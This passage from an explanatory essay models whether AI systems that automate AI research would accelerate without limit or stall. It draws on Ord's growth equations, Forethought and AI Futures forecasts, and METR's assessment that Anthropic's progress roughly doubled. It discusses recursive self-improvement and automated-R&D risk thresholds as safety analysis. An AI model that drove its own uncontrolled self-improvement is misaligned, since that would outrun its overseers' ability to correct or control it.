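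At $r = 1.2$ the doublings take 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 and 3.4 months. If they kept shrinking at this rate, infinitely many of them would fit into about 46 months. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen. The usual view is that some limit ends this trend first and that the model is useful until then.

At $r = 0.7$ growth follows a power law. With $t$ in months and $S$ starting at 1,

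$$S = (1 + 0.0385\,t)^{3.33}.$$

This curve has the same form as the one for Lenski's bacteria, but its exponent is 3.33 instead of 0.095. This loop becomes 32 times as efficient in four years, so we can infer little about how much a loop will achieve from the fact that it follows a power law.

The value of $r$ affects the time to five doublings much less than the time to ten. An accelerating loop and a slowing one both complete the first five in less than four years, but the next five take one year if the loop is accelerating and eleven if it is slowing. Someone forecasting a modest improvement in software could be wrong about whether growth accelerates and still get the date roughly right.

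Setting $\beta$ to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it makes $\lambda$ equal to 1.2 in the first row, above the model's usual limit of 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.83$, $r$ is still 1.2 and the five doublings take 24 months instead of 23.

### A ceiling that early data can't reveal

To add a ceiling, multiply the growth rate by a term that shrinks to zero as software approaches its maximum efficiency, $S_{max}$:

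$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k S^{r}\left(1 - \frac{S}{S_{max}}\right)$$

The table shows the length of each doubling in months for the accelerating case, $r = 1.2$, with a ceiling at 64 times the starting level.

| Doubling | No ceiling | Ceiling at 64 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Second | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Sixth | 3.0 | Never finishes |

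Growth under the ceiling accelerates for four doublings. The fifth is a little slow, and the sixth never finishes. A researcher who had timed only the first two doublings would estimate $r$ at about 1.17 and have no reason to suspect a ceiling. A higher ceiling is even harder to detect. With a ceiling of 1,000 times the starting level, the fifth doubling ends after 23 months of growth, only five days later than it would with no ceiling.

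*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the example of world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A hyperbola fitted this growth well, and a well-known 1960 paper used one to project an infinite population by 2026. The curve described past growth accurately but contained no information about its limit. In 2019, the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

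This is a problem for confident sceptics as well as confident believers. Neither accelerating progress nor the near-certainty of an eventual ceiling shows how far away that ceiling is. Ord says that a curve might level off only many orders of magnitude above its starting point. In that case, the explosive model would be accurate for most of the growth.

### Where each kind of stagnation enters

Nobody has calibrated this model on digital organisms, so the following correspondence is an inference from how each kind of stagnation works.

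| Kind of stagnation | Change to the model | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements get steadily harder to find | Higher $\beta$, so lower $r$ | Slows, but never stops |
| Ideas become too similar | Lower $\lambda$, so lower $r$ | Extra AI researchers add less |
| The evaluator or the space of possible designs runs out | A ceiling on $S$ | Stops |
| Long stasis between innovations | Waiting time between jumps | Pauses, then resumes |

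Diversity collapse has an especially direct effect because $\lambda$ measures duplicated work. When reinforcement learning narrowed one model's speedrun proposals to little more than two ideas, running more copies of that model would mostly have repeated those ideas. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.8 and a varied group of AI researchers has a $\lambda$ of 0.9. Then $r$ is about 1.1 and growth accelerates. If the researchers become so alike that $\lambda$ falls to 0.6, $r$ drops to 0.75 and growth slows, even though each researcher is as capable as before.

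Pauses are easy to mistake for low returns. One Tierra run looked permanently static until a sudden jump. If an AI loop with $r = 1.2$ stalled for two years for lack of a new idea, its first five doublings would take 47 months, almost the same as uninterrupted growth at $r = 0.7$. But the sixth doubling would take the paused loop three months and the slow one 17.

Each round of the loop unavoidably takes some time, which Ord calls the *generation time*. He shows that growth can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. The size of the improvement in each round matters surprisingly little, as long as the improvements don't add up to a finite total.

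Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and then work twice as fast, the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, and all of them finish within four years. But if no round can take less than six weeks, because manufacturing chips or training a model takes time, growth settles at a doubling every six weeks. Speed then still grows more than 250-fold in a year, but there is no singularity. Ord concludes that a loop like this will by default grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite.

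### Forethought's estimate of r

Ord published his analysis with Forethought, an Oxford research organisation that has done much of the work on whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden produced a forecast there that added a limit to the standard model. Their starting values for $r$ ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so the sum above for $r = 1.2$ is close to their central case. They estimated that software would reach its limits after another 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at recent rates.

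Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. The gap between these estimates largely reflects the chance of a plateau, where an intelligence explosion starts but then stalls because returns diminish or little room for improvement remains.

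The wide range for $r$ is a weakness, because it includes both accelerating and slowing growth. It also describes the early stages, before a loop has used up its easier ideas. Ord finds a vertical asymptote less likely than the economists' equations imply, because those equations let the loop run infinitely fast. But he doesn't dispute that growth could be extremely fast for a while.

In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, list ways in which an acceleration could fizzle out. Both also co-wrote a related paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Research might run short of data, of computing power for training or running models, or of experiments. AI might also improve at research tasks without improving much at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.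 They call their parameter estimates very loose, and they are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. That is also the part of the loop where experiments on self-improving agents have so far shown the least.

### AI 2027 and its successor

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in early 2027, research accelerates, and superintelligence arrives by about the end of that year. The scenario describes a single path, which doesn't include a plateau.

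At the end of 2025 the same team released the AI Futures Model, which simulates many paths. Its forecasts for full automation of coding were on average about three years later than those of the team's previous model, mainly because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. After full automation, the outcome depends on a comparison like the one between $\lambda$ and $\beta$. If AI's judgement about which experiments to run improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each stage is shorter than the last. Otherwise progress slows. One of METR's researchers has built a simplified version of this model, according to METR's February 2026 progress report.

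Evidence from inside Anthropic soon tested the assumption behind the three-year delay. In November 2026, it suggested that AI was already helping a great deal.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free tokens for the work but no payment.

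The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The estimate depends a good deal on how one analyses it:

| Quantity | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth in AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
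| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

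Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and it describes the important evidence it had to leave out, but it adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is probably the most important part for the question of a plateau.

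In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

The finding surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks events are now several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

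### What a doubled pace implies about r

When AI starts doing research, it adds a large amount of labour all at once, so progress speeds up even if $r$ is low. The value of $r$ determines whether the faster pace lasts.

Suppose the arrival of AI researchers cuts the doubling time of software from six months to three. If $r$ is 0.7, the next doublings take 3.7, 4.5, 5.6 and 6.9 months, so the advantage is gone after four doublings. If $r$ is 1.2, they take 2.6, 2.3, 2.0 and 1.7 months. Over the first twelve months, average progress would be about 1.6 times the old pace in the slowing case and 2.6 times in the accelerating one. Both figures fall within METR's 95% interval. The comparison is rough because AECI also reflects growth in computing power, but one year of data with that much uncertainty isn't enough to determine $r$.

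Epoch AI had a similar problem with public benchmarks. In the best fit on three measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as well, and a fourth measure showed no acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to the amount of help that AI must be giving. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and saw only the public version. Her argument has three steps:

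1. Capabilities depend on algorithms and on training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve at perhaps two to three times the old rate for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour when experiments are held fixed. A speed-up of two to three times then requires four to nine times as much labour.
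3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Several months into the acceleration, the labour needed just to maintain it is higher, maybe ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure. Cotra writes that if this speed-up keeps growing as the models improve, naive extrapolation suggests superintelligence within a year. That is much sooner than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, have projected.

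The same arithmetic can support a more pessimistic reading. If ten times the labour only doubles the pace, returns to labour alone are poor. Suppose somebody estimated $r$ at 1.2 from a period when researchers and experiments grew together. If only AI labour can now grow quickly, and the two inputs matter equally, the effective $\lambda$ halves and $r$ falls to 0.6. This assumes that better software doesn't make experiments much cheaper, which is uncertain. So Cotra and a sceptic could agree on every number in her calculation and still disagree about next year, because they disagree about whether AI labour will grow fast enough to make up for the shortage of experiments.

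### Naam's weak loop and the choice of axes

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues from power-law fits that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but with sharply diminishing returns. He suspects that better AI may be necessary just to keep up the present pace, which is close to Cotra's third step.

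If loop strength translates directly into $r$, with 1 as the break-even point, Naam's figure corresponds to an $r$ of 0.1 to 0.2. In the worked example, five doublings at $r = 0.15$ would take about eleven years. The conversion is rough, but it puts his estimate far from Forethought's median.

One of the arguments Naam published in September was that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's evidence counts against that, at least for Anthropic. It counts less against his claim about the strength of the loop, since a weak loop can also produce a temporary speed-up.

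A more basic objection to any fit of this kind is that the exponent depends on what the vertical axis measures. Suppose a benchmark index goes from 100 to 110 to 120 as research effort doubles twice. If index points are the right unit for capability, each doubling of effort raises capability by 10% or less, and returns are very poor. But if every ten points represent a doubling of what the system can do, the same measurements imply that capability doubles each time effort does, and $r$ is 1.

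Ord uses chess to illustrate the problem. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which looks like steady progress. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and if playing strength is measured by the odds of winning, the same programs have improved exponentially. He sees no agreed way to decide which kind of scale to use for intelligence.

This helps the optimists no more than it helps Naam. METR's doubling is in points per year on an index, so it is evidence about acceleration only if a point at the top of the scale is worth as much as a point lower down. Measuring the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, as in the standard model, avoids some of this problem because efficiency has a natural unit, but it doesn't show how much more useful the new system is.

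### Friction in the loop

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI will become central to AI research but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. He says runaway improvement requires a closed loop, bigger gains from each model than from the last, and no loss of efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all three.

This friction arises partly because AI can automate only a narrow range of research. An agent can lower a model's test error by trial and error, but that doesn't always make the model more useful, and the best human researchers get many improvements to work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other things. He also expects more "loss and repetition" as companies add agents, which corresponds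 to a low $\lambda$ in the model.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, thinks recursive improvement would need more variety than AI agents currently have. They are many instances of the same trained model, so they tend to converge on the same tasks. He also notes that benchmarks favour problems whose answers a computer can check, so METR's result may be weak evidence about the other abilities that self-improvement needs.

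These are plausible reasons for a lower $r$, but neither Lambert nor Salvaggio estimates how much lower. The meaning of the linear progress prediction also depends on the scale. A straight line on a logarithmic index would be exponential growth in capability, the $r = 1$ case, and would still bring a 32-fold gain in two and a half years. If software efficiency grew in a straight line, $\beta$ would have to equal $1 + \lambda$, and $r$ could be no higher than 0.5. Lambert wrote in March, before METR's assessment. A year at double speed does not fit linear progress on the index, though it could still turn out to be the steep part of a curve that flattens.

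### Falling research productivity

Thorstad mainly objects that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. They need to show that growth would stay rapid while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, not just that it is rapid now. As evidence, he cites past declines in research productivity. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept to Moore's law, doubling in capacity about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind them fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014.

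The chip example supports him less than it seems to. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times. Research effort rose about 18-fold to keep up that pace, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity, so $r$ was about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but the returns were still far above the level at which a closed loop would accelerate. Declining productivity shows only that $\beta$ is greater than zero, which every version of the standard model already includes. Whether a closed loop would accelerate depends on whether $\beta$ exceeds $\lambda$.

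An $r$ of 5 for chips doesn't carry over to AI software, and a chip with a million times the capacity isn't a million times as intelligent. Thorstad himself questions that kind of comparison. Past returns also don't meet his demand for evidence of *sustained* growth, because they don't show where a ceiling is. Some advocates have in mind an increase of roughly three orders of magnitude, which is ten doublings. In the worked example, ten doublings take three years at $r = 1.2$ and fifteen at $r = 0.7$, but can't be reached under a ceiling of 64.

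### Which forecasts already allow for a plateau

Most of the quantitative forecasts have some room for stagnation, so evidence that loops stall would shift their probabilities instead of refuting them.

| Forecast | Does it allow for a plateau? |
|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden at Forethought | Yes, with an explicit limit on software and a chance that $r$ starts below 1 |
| Ord | Yes; growth departs from the explosive curve when generation times stop falling or capability nears a limit |
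| METR researchers' economic model | Yes, through several bottlenecks, none of which they consider proven |
| AI Futures Model | Partly; progress slows in runs where ideas get harder faster than AI's judgement improves |
| *AI 2027* | No, because it follows one path all the way to superintelligence |
| Cotra's extrapolation | No; she presents it as what follows if the acceleration compounds |

Anthropic's position also leaves room for a plateau. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls full recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" but says it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

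The effect of a plateau on these forecasts would depend on how much progress came before it. Davidson and Houlden's lowest limit still allows six years' worth of progress, so a plateau there would shorten an explosion without preventing it. They think a milder outcome is likely, with more than three years' worth of progress in less than one year. That would be ruled out only if the loop stalled within the first three years' worth of progress, or if returns were so low that this progress took a year or more.
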